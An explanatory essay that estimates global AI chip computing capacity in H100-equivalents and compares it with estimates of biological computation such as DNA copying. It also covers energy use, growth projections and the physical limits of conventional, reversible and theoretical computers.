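Because chips differ in speed, researchers usually convert them into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. For its *AI Chip Sales* database, the research group Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

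### Laughlin's total for mid-2025

Laughlin's figure for machines in *the singularity* was a rough guess that all the world's computers, phones included, were equal to 30 million H100s:

3 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 100 = 6 × 10²⁴ bit operations per second

Dividing by the mass of the Earth gave him 0.001 oklo for machines, against 50 for life.

AI chips made up less than half of Laughlin's total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. The other 18 million would have to be phones, laptops and ordinary servers, with a combined speed of 3.6 × 10²² FLOP/s.

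Lloyd and Reilly estimated a much lower total of 10²⁰ to 10²² logical operations a second. They multiplied 10 to 100 billion processors by 10 to 100 billion operations a second each. As a check, they multiplied 10¹¹ watts of computing power by 10¹⁰ operations per joule. The wattage is reasonable, but an H100 performs 2.9 × 10¹² FLOPs per joule, nearly 300 times as many as they assumed. The 12 million H100-equivalents alone perform 2.4 × 10²² FLOP/s, above the top of their range even if each FLOP counts as only one operation.

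The two estimates leave the contribution of everyday devices very uncertain. The number of AI chips is much better documented and growing faster, so AI chips alone are a better basis for comparison.

### The count at the end of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. Applying that growth rate to the September 2025 figure gives about 42 million for September 2026.

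Adding up quarterly sales gives nearly the same answer. The last quarter of 2025 added about 4 million. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, the next three quarters would add 5, 6.3 and 7.9 million, bringing the total to about 39 million. The 7.9 million figure fits a separate estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, since Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity.

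Chips take anything from a few weeks to several months to install, so roughly 40 million H100-equivalents were probably running in December 2026:

4 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 100 = 8 × 10²⁴ bit operations per second

The computing capacity of AI chips alone now exceeds Laughlin's 2025 total for all computers. His figure of 3 × 10²⁹ for DNA copying is about 37,500 times the capacity of AI chips, or about 26,000 times the capacity of AI chips and everyday devices combined if his estimate of 18 million H100-equivalents for those devices still holds. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. They also leave out smaller chip makers and don't subtract retired chips, although so many chips are new that retirements make little difference.

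### Number formats and idle chips

Laughlin gave the H100's speed as 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists 1.979 × 10¹⁵ as its speed in an 8-bit format. Halving the number of bits generally doubles a chip's speed, so the 16-bit speed is about 10¹⁵. Laughlin's figure of 100 bit operations per FLOP suits 16-bit numbers, which have 64 pairings of digits per multiplication. He therefore multiplied the 8-bit speed by the 16-bit workload, which made his result about twice as high as it should be.

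Using 8-bit numbers throughout further lowers the number of bit operations per FLOP. A common 8-bit floating-point format keeps only 4 significant binary digits, so multiplying two numbers involves 16 pairings of digits, a quarter as many as before. If the number of bit operations falls in proportion, each FLOP takes about 25.

| Machines and method | Calculation | Bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
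| All computers, mid-2025, Laughlin's method | 3 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 100 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| AI chips, end of 2026, Laughlin's method | 4 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 100 | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| AI chips, end of 2026, 16-bit throughout | 4 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 100 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| AI chips, end of 2026, 8-bit throughout | 4 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 25 | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| As above, at 40% of peak speed | 2 × 10²⁴ × 0.4 | 8 × 10²³ |

The last row allows for idle time. The other rows assume every chip runs at its rated peak, which no chip does for long. Chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips, and *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* assumes 40% of peak speed for a training run. Phones and laptops sit idle most of the day, so the adjustment for them would be much larger.

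The number format can reverse a ranking. Laughlin gives 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs over about 100 days for training the language model GPT-4.5. The average, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, is about 13 times the speed of the supercomputer El Capitan (he wrote 50 times). But El Capitan's speed is for 64-bit numbers, which take 2,809 pairings per multiplication. If the training used 16-bit numbers, it averaged 1.5 × 10²¹ pairings a second, fewer than El Capitan's 4.9 × 10²¹.

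Since the 2010s AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, so some of the growth in FLOP/s added little or nothing in bit operations. Coun
ting in H100-equivalents avoids this problem because it uses 8-bit speeds throughout. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds little or no room to shrink the numbers further.

Useful work can also grow faster than the number of operations. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a trained model depends heavily on how fast chips can read memory and exchange data, and newer chips had improved more at these than at arithmetic.

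### The electricity behind the count

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025:

485 TWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 0.055 TW, or 55 gigawatts

It projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts.

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which gives a rough figure for the share of that power the AI chips need. Epoch AI estimated how many H100-equivalents the data centres held.

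| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | 1,100 |

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the other server parts, networks and cooling in a data centre roughly double that. Power use per H100-equivalent has fallen because newer chips do more computation per watt. At about 1,000 watts each, the 40 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026 would need 40 gigawatts.

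The last column implies that efficiency improved by about 34% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rate for a dataset of 500 systems built since 2019. For individual chips, Epoch AI gives both 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year. The 34% rate lies between these two figures.

### Energy per bit operation

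Dividing a chip's power by its rate gives the energy it uses for each operation. For an H100:

700 W ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ × 100 per second) = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

This is 1.2 million times the Landauer bound of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B200, from the generation of chips that makes up most of its recent sales, draws up to 1,000 watts and performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic:

1,000 W ÷ (4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 100 per second) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

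| System | Joules per bit operation | Multiple of the Landauer bound |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers in 2017, from Kempes and colleagues | 5.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 180 million |
| AI data centre at the end of 2026, everything included | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 million |
| H100 chip alone | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 million |
| B200 chip alone | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 770,000 |
| DNA copying, by Laughlin's count | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 66 |

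The last row uses 12 ATP for each of the two letters in a pair and Laughlin's figure of ten bit operations per pair. If a FLOP counted as 25 bit operations instead of 100, the energies for AI chips and data centres would be four times as high.

Data centres use about 100 times less energy per bit operation than the supercomputers of 2017. Some of this gain comes from comparing AI chips, which perform simple arithmetic in bulk, with general scientific machines. Cells copying DNA still use about 18,000 times less energy per operation than an H100, by Laughlin's count.

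### What it would take to match DNA copying

Performing 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations a second on H100s would take

3 × 10²⁹ × 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁵ watts

That power, about 10¹⁵ watts, is more than 50 times the 18.5 terawatts that all human technology uses. Even B200s would need 6.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 36 times that total. Sunlight could supply 10¹⁵ watts, which is only 0.6% of what reaches the Earth. But at 29 watts per square metre, the yield of a typical solar panel in 2011, collecting it would take 36 million square kilometres of panels, about a quarter of the world's land.

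Life does the same amount of copying with about 60 gigawatts, close to what the world's data centres used in 2025. Laughlin's 30 million H100s would draw 21 gigawatts, so life's 50,000-fold lead in 2025 came from using about 3 times as much power about 18,000 times as efficiently. Building more data centres would quickly close the power gap but not the efficiency gap.

Suppose that computing could draw 1 terawatt, almost nine times the projection for all data centres in 2030. To match life's copying, each bit operation could then use at most

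10¹² W ÷ (3 × 10²⁹ per second) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules

An H100 would have to become about 1,050 times more efficient, and today's data centres, with their cooling and networks, 1,500 times. If efficiency improved by 34% a year, data centres would take 25 years to reach that level. At Epoch AI's two rates for chips, they would take 22 or 28 years. If data centres had only the 114 gigawatts projected for 2030, the H100 would have to become 9,200 times more efficient and whole data centres about 13,000 times. At 34% a year, data centres would then take 32 years.

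Both targets are still more than 100 times the Landauer bound, so the bound doesn't rule them out. The weak point is the assumption that chips will keep improving at the recent rate for decades.

### When machines would overtake

If machine capacity keeps growing by the same factor each year, the time until it reaches a given figure is

years = ln(target ÷ present capacity) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

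The right growth factor is uncertain. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT appeared. Quarterly additions to capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may be slowing further, although Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin.

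A 2025 forecast supports growth of about 2.5-fold a year or slightly less. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. That implies about 41 million in December 2026, close to the estimate of 40 million.

The table starts from 8 × 10²⁴ bit operations a second, or 8 × 10²² FLOP/s, at the end of 2026. The 1.34 column assumes that power stays at 40 gigawatts and only efficiency improves. The last column gives the power machines would need at the crossing date in the 2.5 column if efficiency improves by 34% a year.

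| Biological figure (per second) | Growth needed | Date at 3.3× a year | Date at 2.5× a year | Date at 1.34× a year | Power needed at 2.5× (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion human brains, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each | 100 times | 2031 | 2032 | 2043 | 9 × 10¹¹ |
| DNA copying, 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations | 37,500 times | 2036 | 2038 | 2063 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| The same copying, counting each pair of letters as one FLOP | 400,000 times | 2038 | 2041 | 2071 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
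| Bio-ops, low estimate of 10³³ | 1.3 × 10⁸ times | 2043 | 2047 | 2091 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bio-ops, high estimate of 10³⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ times | 2046 | 2052 | 2106 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kurian's protein fibres, 10⁴¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ times | 2058 | 2067 | 2154 | 4 × 10²¹ |

If machine computation grows 2.5-fold a year, it would overtake "life" between 2038 and 2067, depending on what counts as an operation. If only new DNA sequences count, at about 10²⁰ a second, machines overtook life long ago. Each tenfold change in the estimate for life moves the date by 2.5 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and by almost 8 years at 1.34-fold. The machine count is also uncertain by a factor of ten because of number formats and idle time, which moves the date by the same amount again.

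The energy test applies to machines too, and most of the dates in the 2.5 column fail it. In 2038 AI chips would need 5 × 10¹³ watts, nearly three times all the power that people now use. The high estimate for bio-ops would take almost twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and Kurian's figure about 20,000 times as much. Only the first row, at 0.9 terawatts, looks remotely possible on that schedule, and it would still need about eight times the power projected for all data centres in 2030.

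Money would also run short. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and the largest buyers have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. If total spending grew at that rate, it would equal today's world output in about nine years, before the 2038 date. Epoch AI concludes that growth can continue for long only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

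In the slower column, power is not a problem, but efficiency has to keep improving for much longer. Matching Laughlin's figure in 2063 with 40 gigawatts would require each bit operation to use only 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 46 times the Landauer bound. Matching even the low estimate for bio-ops at that power would require 4 × 10⁻²³ joules, about a seventieth of the bound, so ordinary irreversible computers could never do it.

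A date between the two columns is more realistic for DNA copying. If power grows to 1 terawatt and efficiency keeps improving by 34% a year, machines would match Laughlin's figure around 2052. If total machine computation instead grew fivefold a year, the rate Laughlin mentioned, machines would overtake life in early 2032. But the stock of AI chips grew only about half that fast in the year Li measured.

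### Kurian's 160 years and 14 years

Kurian calculated two overtaking dates of his own, using life's whole history as the target. He assumed that 10¹⁰ computers, each performing 10¹⁸ operations a second, had run for the past two years, which he rounded up to 10⁸ seconds, for a total of 10³⁶ operations. He called this an overestimate. It is a large one, because even by Laughlin's method, AI chips together perform less than a thousandth of the assumed 10²⁸ operations a second.

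He then applied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. To go from 10³⁶ operations in two years to the 10⁶⁰ he assigned to life since the Earth formed, machines would need

2 years × log₂(10⁶⁰ ÷ 10³⁶) ≈ 160 years

The 160-year result depends heavily on the target. Kurian notes that the wait would be about a quarter as long if only nerve cells counted, which gives about 40 years. The result also depends on the growth rate. Doubling every two years is growth of 1.41-fold a year, and at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the 160 years would become 60.

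No known power supply could run ordinary computers fast enough to meet either schedule. Performing 10⁶⁰ operations in 10⁸ seconds requires 10⁵² operations per second. If each operation erased one bit at the Landauer bound, the machines would give off 3 × 10³¹ watts of heat, about 75,000 times the output of the Sun.

For quantum computers, Kurian assumed 10⁴ machines performing 10¹² operations a second, or 10²⁴ operations in the first two years. His starting point is the day when quantum computers with effective error correction clearly outperform ordinary ones, which he supposes will come within 20 years. From then on he used Neven's law, named after Hartmut Neven of Google, under which quantum computing power grows doubly exponentially. After S periods of two years, the starting number is multiplied by 2 to the power 2^S:

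| Years | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 256 |
| 8 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 12 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 14 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

To reach 10⁶⁰, the machines' total would have to grow by a factor of 10³⁶, which would happen just before year 14. Nearly half of that growth, measured in powers of ten, would happen in the last two years. About three years after matching life, the machines would also match every operation that Kurian thinks the observable universe could have performed. He points out that an error of 30 orders of magnitude in the starting number would move that last date by less than a year. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed growth law, which makes the prediction less robust than it looks.

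That law describes how hard a quantum computer is to simulate, not how many operations it performs. Each additional qubit doubles the memory that an ordinary computer needs for the simulation. As Kurian explains, storing a general state of 27 qubits takes about a gigabyte, and storing one of 37 takes about a terabyte. If the number of qubits grows exponentially, the difficulty of simulating them grows doubly exponentially. But a quantum gate acting on one of 37 qubits is still one operation, however much work an ordinary computer would have to do to simulate it.

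If the number of qubits doubled every two years and each took part in as many operations a second as before, the total number of operations would also double only every two years. Going from 10²⁴ to 10⁶⁰ operations would then take about 240 years instead of 14. Kurian himself calls Neven's law a "gross approximation" and writes that machines will not achieve such idealised growth in practice.

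## The limits that physics sets on machines

The dates given for machines overtaking biological computation all assume that hardware keeps improving until then. Physics limits that improvement regardless of what biology has achieved. The nearest limit applies only to the kind of chip now in use, and the furthest applies to anything made of matter and energy.

### Conventional chips

Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS. A CMOS circuit stores a bit as electric charge, with a charged wire standing for 1 and a discharged wire for 0. To change a 1 to a 0, the circuit drains the charge, and the stored energy turns into heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how small that energy could become.

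They began with the transistors. Like Cannell, they think switching one reliably takes far more energy than the Landauer bound, and they estimate 10 to 100 times as much. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch during each multiplication. Real chips also need transistors for control. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle.

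Charging a wire takes energy proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and to the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors use less energy, but a millimetre of wire has about the same capacitance whatever their size, and that figure hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts would help more. In theory transistors can work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor carries only four times as much current when it is on as when it is off, and Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone could build complex circuits that way. They set the practical minimum at 0.1 volts.

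| Input | Range | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance of wire (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Length of each wire (metres) | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.245 |

With the middle values, transistors and wires use about the same energy:

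1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors

6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.245² ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the wires

Together they would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew the inputs at random from their ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because whenever one of the two energy requirements comes out high, it dominates the total. Since a 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much work as a 4-bit one, their estimate is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

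The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, and Ho and colleagues summarise the remaining improvement as 50 to 1,000 times. The central figure may be optimistic because it mostly counts short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. On current hardware, reading one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. The estimate also excludes optical, analog and reversible designs, so it applies to only one technology. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a similar figure for that technology, roughly a hundredfold, and about a millionfold if chips could approach the Landauer bound.

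By Laughlin's count of 100 bit operations per FLOP, a chip 207 times as efficient as an H100 would use 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit operation, still nearly 6,000 times the Landauer bound. Matching his figure for DNA copying with such chips would take about 5 terawatts, more than a quarter of the power all human technology uses today. Doing it with 1 terawatt would require chips 1,050 times as efficient as an H100, which is just beyond the optimistic end of the range.

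Nvidia's B200 has already achieved some of the 207-fold improvement, leaving about 130-fold. At 34% a year, the rest would take about 17 years. Better manufacturing alone would take far longer. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021, a gain of about 11% a year.

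### Erasing bits with all of Earth's sunlight

A better technology could in principle get all the way down to the Landauer bound. If it used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it could perform

1.7 × 10¹⁷ W ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 6 × 10³⁷ erasures per second

That is about 200 million times Laughlin's figure for DNA copying. Even today's chips would do far more than life does if they had that much power:

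| Hardware running on all of Earth's sunlight | Bit operations per second | Multiple of life's DNA copying |
|---|---|---|
| B200 chips | 8 × 10³¹ | 260 |
| CMOS chips at the estimated limit | 10³⁴ | 33,000 |
| Erasure at the Landauer bound | 6 × 10³⁷ | 200 million |

No real collector could capture all of this energy. Typical 2011 solar panels covering the whole globe would supply about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ watts, a little under a tenth of the total.

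Wolpert had already argued that the flow of sunlight limits the rate of computation by the whole biosphere, because sunlight supplies almost all the energy for computation and labour at the Earth's surface. The same limit applies to a human civilisation that stays on the surface and uses only sunlight, even if it takes over all of Earth's resources.

The argument doesn't require choosing a unit, because it holds however an observer divides the physical states of the biosphere into computational ones. But it limits only the part of computation that reduces entropy, so 6 × 10³⁷ is a limit on erasures, not on all operations. Wolpert also explains that real systems would fall short of the limit because a device that uses the minimum energy for one pattern of inputs wastes energy on any other.

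### Nuclear power, cold and space

Nuclear power would free a civilisation from the limit on sunlight, but the heat would still have to leave the planet. Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and radiates the same amount back into space. The power a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If nuclear-powered machines released an extra 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, 1% of what Earth absorbs, the temperature would have to rise by about a quarter of 1%:

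255 K × 0.01 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.6 degrees

Here 255 kelvin is the temperature at which Earth radiates to space. The calculation leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would add to the warming. If the machines released as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the same formula gives a rise of more than 60 degrees. Solar panels cause much less warming, because most of the sunlight they collect would have heated the ground anyway. Heat would therefore limit nuclear-powered computing on the Earth's surface well before it used as much power as sunlight supplies.

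Colder computers need less energy per erasure, since the Landauer bound is proportional to temperature. At 4 kelvin it is 75 times lower than at 300. But a computer at 4 kelvin in a room at 300 kelvin needs a refrigerator, and even an ideal one releases 75 joules into the room for each joule of heat the computer produces. This exactly cancels the saving, and real refrigerators do worse. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips at about 4 kelvin with an estimated five times the minimum energy. Its makers claim a millionfold advantage over today's chips, but the energy needed for cooling reduces it considerably.

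In space, a computer can radiate its heat directly to a cold sky, but its surface area limits how fast it can do so. A square metre at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts, enough for 1.6 × 10²³ erasures a second at the Landauer bound. At 30 kelvin each erasure takes a tenth of the energy, but the same square metre radiates only a ten-thousandth of the power, so the computer needs a thousand times the area to perform as many erasures a second.

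Machines in space could also use far more energy. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times what reaches the Earth. Machines that captured all of it and ran at 300 kelvin could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

### How reversible computing avoids the bound

A reversible computer has no minimum energy per step because it never erases information. It could keep a record of every step, but the record would soon fill its memory. In 1973, Bennett solved this by running the computation forward, copying the answer, and then running everything backward, which clears the record without erasing information. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), this takes twice as long as an ordinary computation.

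In 1989 Bennett showed how to trade time against memory. Suppose a computation has eight stages. The simplest method saves the result of every stage and then undoes the first seven, which takes 15 stage runs and memory for eight results. Another method computes the first half, uses its result to compute the second half, and then undoes the first half, dividing each half in the same way. This takes 27 stage runs but stores at most four results at once.

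Correcting errors also takes energy. A reversible machine that makes a mistake cannot get back to its starting point by running backward, so it has to detect the mistake and discard it. Lloyd puts the minimum energy for this at kT ln 2 per error. At room temperature, correcting even 10²⁰ errors a second would require a minimum of only 0.3 watts, so this limit matters only for extremely fast or unreliable machines.

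Speed is a bigger problem, because moving charge through a wire always produces some heat, and moving it faster produces more. If a circuit changes its voltages slowly enough, it can return most of the energy to the power supply, a method called adiabatic switching. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing such circuits, reports that the energy used per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, so an operation at half the speed uses about half the energy. The chip also performs half as many operations a second, so its power falls to about a quarter. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-computing company Vaire, gave FirstPrinciples the same figures. Two chips at half speed would then do the work of one at full speed for about half the power. AI suits this approach because many chips can share the work.

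Reducing the energy a hundredfold in this way would take about a hundred times as many chips. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 sold for $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Buying a second chip to halve that electricity use would therefore cost $30,000 and save about $1,500. Reversible chips will make economic sense only if hardware becomes much cheaper relative to power, or if operators cannot get enough power or remove the heat.

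A partly reversible chip saves less energy than the Landauer bound might suggest. *RENESIS* explains that a circuit can recover the charge from a bit only if a later step undoes the computation that produced it. If the circuit discards the bit instead, it loses the full energy of the charge, which is thousands of times more than the Landauer minimum. The extra wires and steps needed to undo computations also use energy, so some circuits save much less than others.

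### What reversible hardware has achieved

*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis blames the inductor, the coil in the power supply that stores the returned energy between steps. About as much power flows in and out of a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and if the coil loses much of it each time, the energy savings disappear.

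Vaire's test chip, Ice River, has the most promising published results. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 the chip drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank of Vaire describes it as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip energy-recycling power supply. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit. If this means an ordinary circuit would use 1.41 times as much energy, the saving is 29%, consistent with Science News' figure.

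Ice River is still far from an AI chip. Earley told eeNews Europe that the engineers had concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic simple and unoptimised (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*). They also used a 22-nanometre process, which is several generations older than those used for current AI chips. A factor of 1.41 is small compared with the 207-fold improvement that may remain for conventional chips.

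DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which store more energy in less space. He estimates that a single layer of them could power a reversible version of a chip that controls a quantum computer at 4 kelvin and gives off at most 165 milliwatts, while converting a chip like the B200 would take hundreds of layers. He therefore expects reversible logic to be useful first in small, very cold devices, where even small amounts of heat are hard to remove.

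### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Even a perfectly reversible computer has a maximum speed, because the Margolus–Levitin bound limits operations per second for a given amount of energy present. Lloyd applied it to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the ultimate laptop. He assumed that all its mass was available as energy, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², and multiplied by 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule:

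9 × 10¹⁶ × 6 × 10³³ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Lloyd calculated the laptop's memory from the greatest entropy its energy can have in a litre, or about 2 × 10³¹ bits. To reach that limit, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin. Lloyd compared this state to a thermonuclear explosion.

Nobody could build the laptop because correcting its errors would produce too much heat. It can get rid of wrong bits only by radiating them from its surface, so it could tolerate at most one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even then, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd concluded that such a computer would have to run below the maximum speed that physics allows. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity also limits how accurately a computer can keep time. This lowers the maximum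 speed about a thousandfold for a machine that does many things at once and a billionfold for one that works step by step.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second, 30 billion times Laughlin's figure for the DNA copying done by all living things. Early quantum computers had already stored bits on single nuclei, although only a few at a time. Getting data in and out would be a serious obstacle, because reading even 10²³ of the bits at 10¹² bits a second would take more than 3,000 years.

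### Growing demand and dying stars

Laughlin also looked at how soon computing might reach the limit set by sunlight. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes his working paper on the subject with the astronomer Fred Adams and two colleagues. If demand keeps growing exponentially, in about a century computers will need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Recent projections lead to almost the same date. The rise from 55 gigawatts in 2025 to 114 in 2030 that the International Energy Agency projects for data centres is about 16% a year. At that rate, the time to reach 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts is

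ln(1.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 5.5 × 10¹⁰) ÷ ln 1.157 ≈ 103 years

The date depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI computing grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency by 34%, its power use would grow 1.87-fold a year and reach the limit in about 25 years. Neither figure is a forecast, because nothing grows exponentially until it uses a planet's entire energy supply. Laughlin, Adams and colleagues accept this, and expect that the economy will either stop depending on ever more computing or stop growing, unless practical reversible computers arrive first.

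They also argue that the energy limit leaves AI a limited time to surpass human intelligence and transform civilisation. This is a weak restriction on AI, since a brain runs on 20 watts and a century is a long time at the present rate of progress.

In their working paper, Laughlin and his colleagues estimate that life's DNA copying does about a million times as much computation as machines do, but that life is only ten times as efficient. Those figures imply that life uses 100,000 times as much power as computers. They estimate that computers use 2 × 10⁻⁷ of Earth's sunlight, or 34 gigawatts, so life would use 3.4 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is close to the total power of the light that drives photosynthesis. They therefore seem to have assigned life's whole energy intake to copying, although copying alone needs only about 60 gigawatts.

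For a civilisation that outgrows its planet, they suggest computing around an old star. Late in life, stars less than about nine times as massive as the Sun swell up and shed carbon-rich dust. As Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) explains, the star would supply both the energy and the material for a cloud of tiny devices that communicate by radio. The best design has about the mass of the Earth, a radius of 220 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and a temperature of 150 to 200 kelvin. It could perform up to 3 × 10⁵⁰ bit operations a second. At the Landauer bound for 175 kelvin, this takes

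3 × 10⁵⁰ × 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 5 × 10²⁹ watts

That is about 1,300 times the Sun's output, which is plausible for a star of this kind. But a signal would take 30 hours to travel from the centre to the edge, and the builders would have to replace the whole computer about every 300 years because the dust keeps flowing outward. The star's dusty phase lasts only about 10,000 years. Existing infrared surveys contain about 200 objects with roughly the right temperature and brightness, but ordinary dust around a star can look similar.

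### Heat and materials

Removing heat becomes a problem long before computers use all of Earth's sunlight. An H100 releases up to 700 watts from 814 square millimetres of silicon, more than 600 times the intensity of sunlight just above the atmosphere. Stacking ten such chips would shorten the wires between them, but ten times as much heat would have to pass through the same outer surface. Spreading the chips out makes cooling easier but slows communication, because light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle at the H100's clock speed. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* identifies heat as the main threat to denser supercomputers and presents reversible computing as the way round it. Reversible chips that give off little heat could sit closer together, which would partly make up for their lower speed.

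Transistors also cannot shrink forever. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats about every 0.5 nanometres, and Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that shrinking will stop by the time the key parts of a transistor measure 0.7 nanometres. Current transistors are much larger than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. In a 3-nanometre process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects 38 nanometres for 2037.

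Hardware would become a problem long before the supply of sunlight did. Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take 1.7 × 10¹⁴ H100-equivalents at 1,000 watts each, about four million times as many as were running at the end of 2026. If they were H100s, their silicon alone would cover 138,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Greece.

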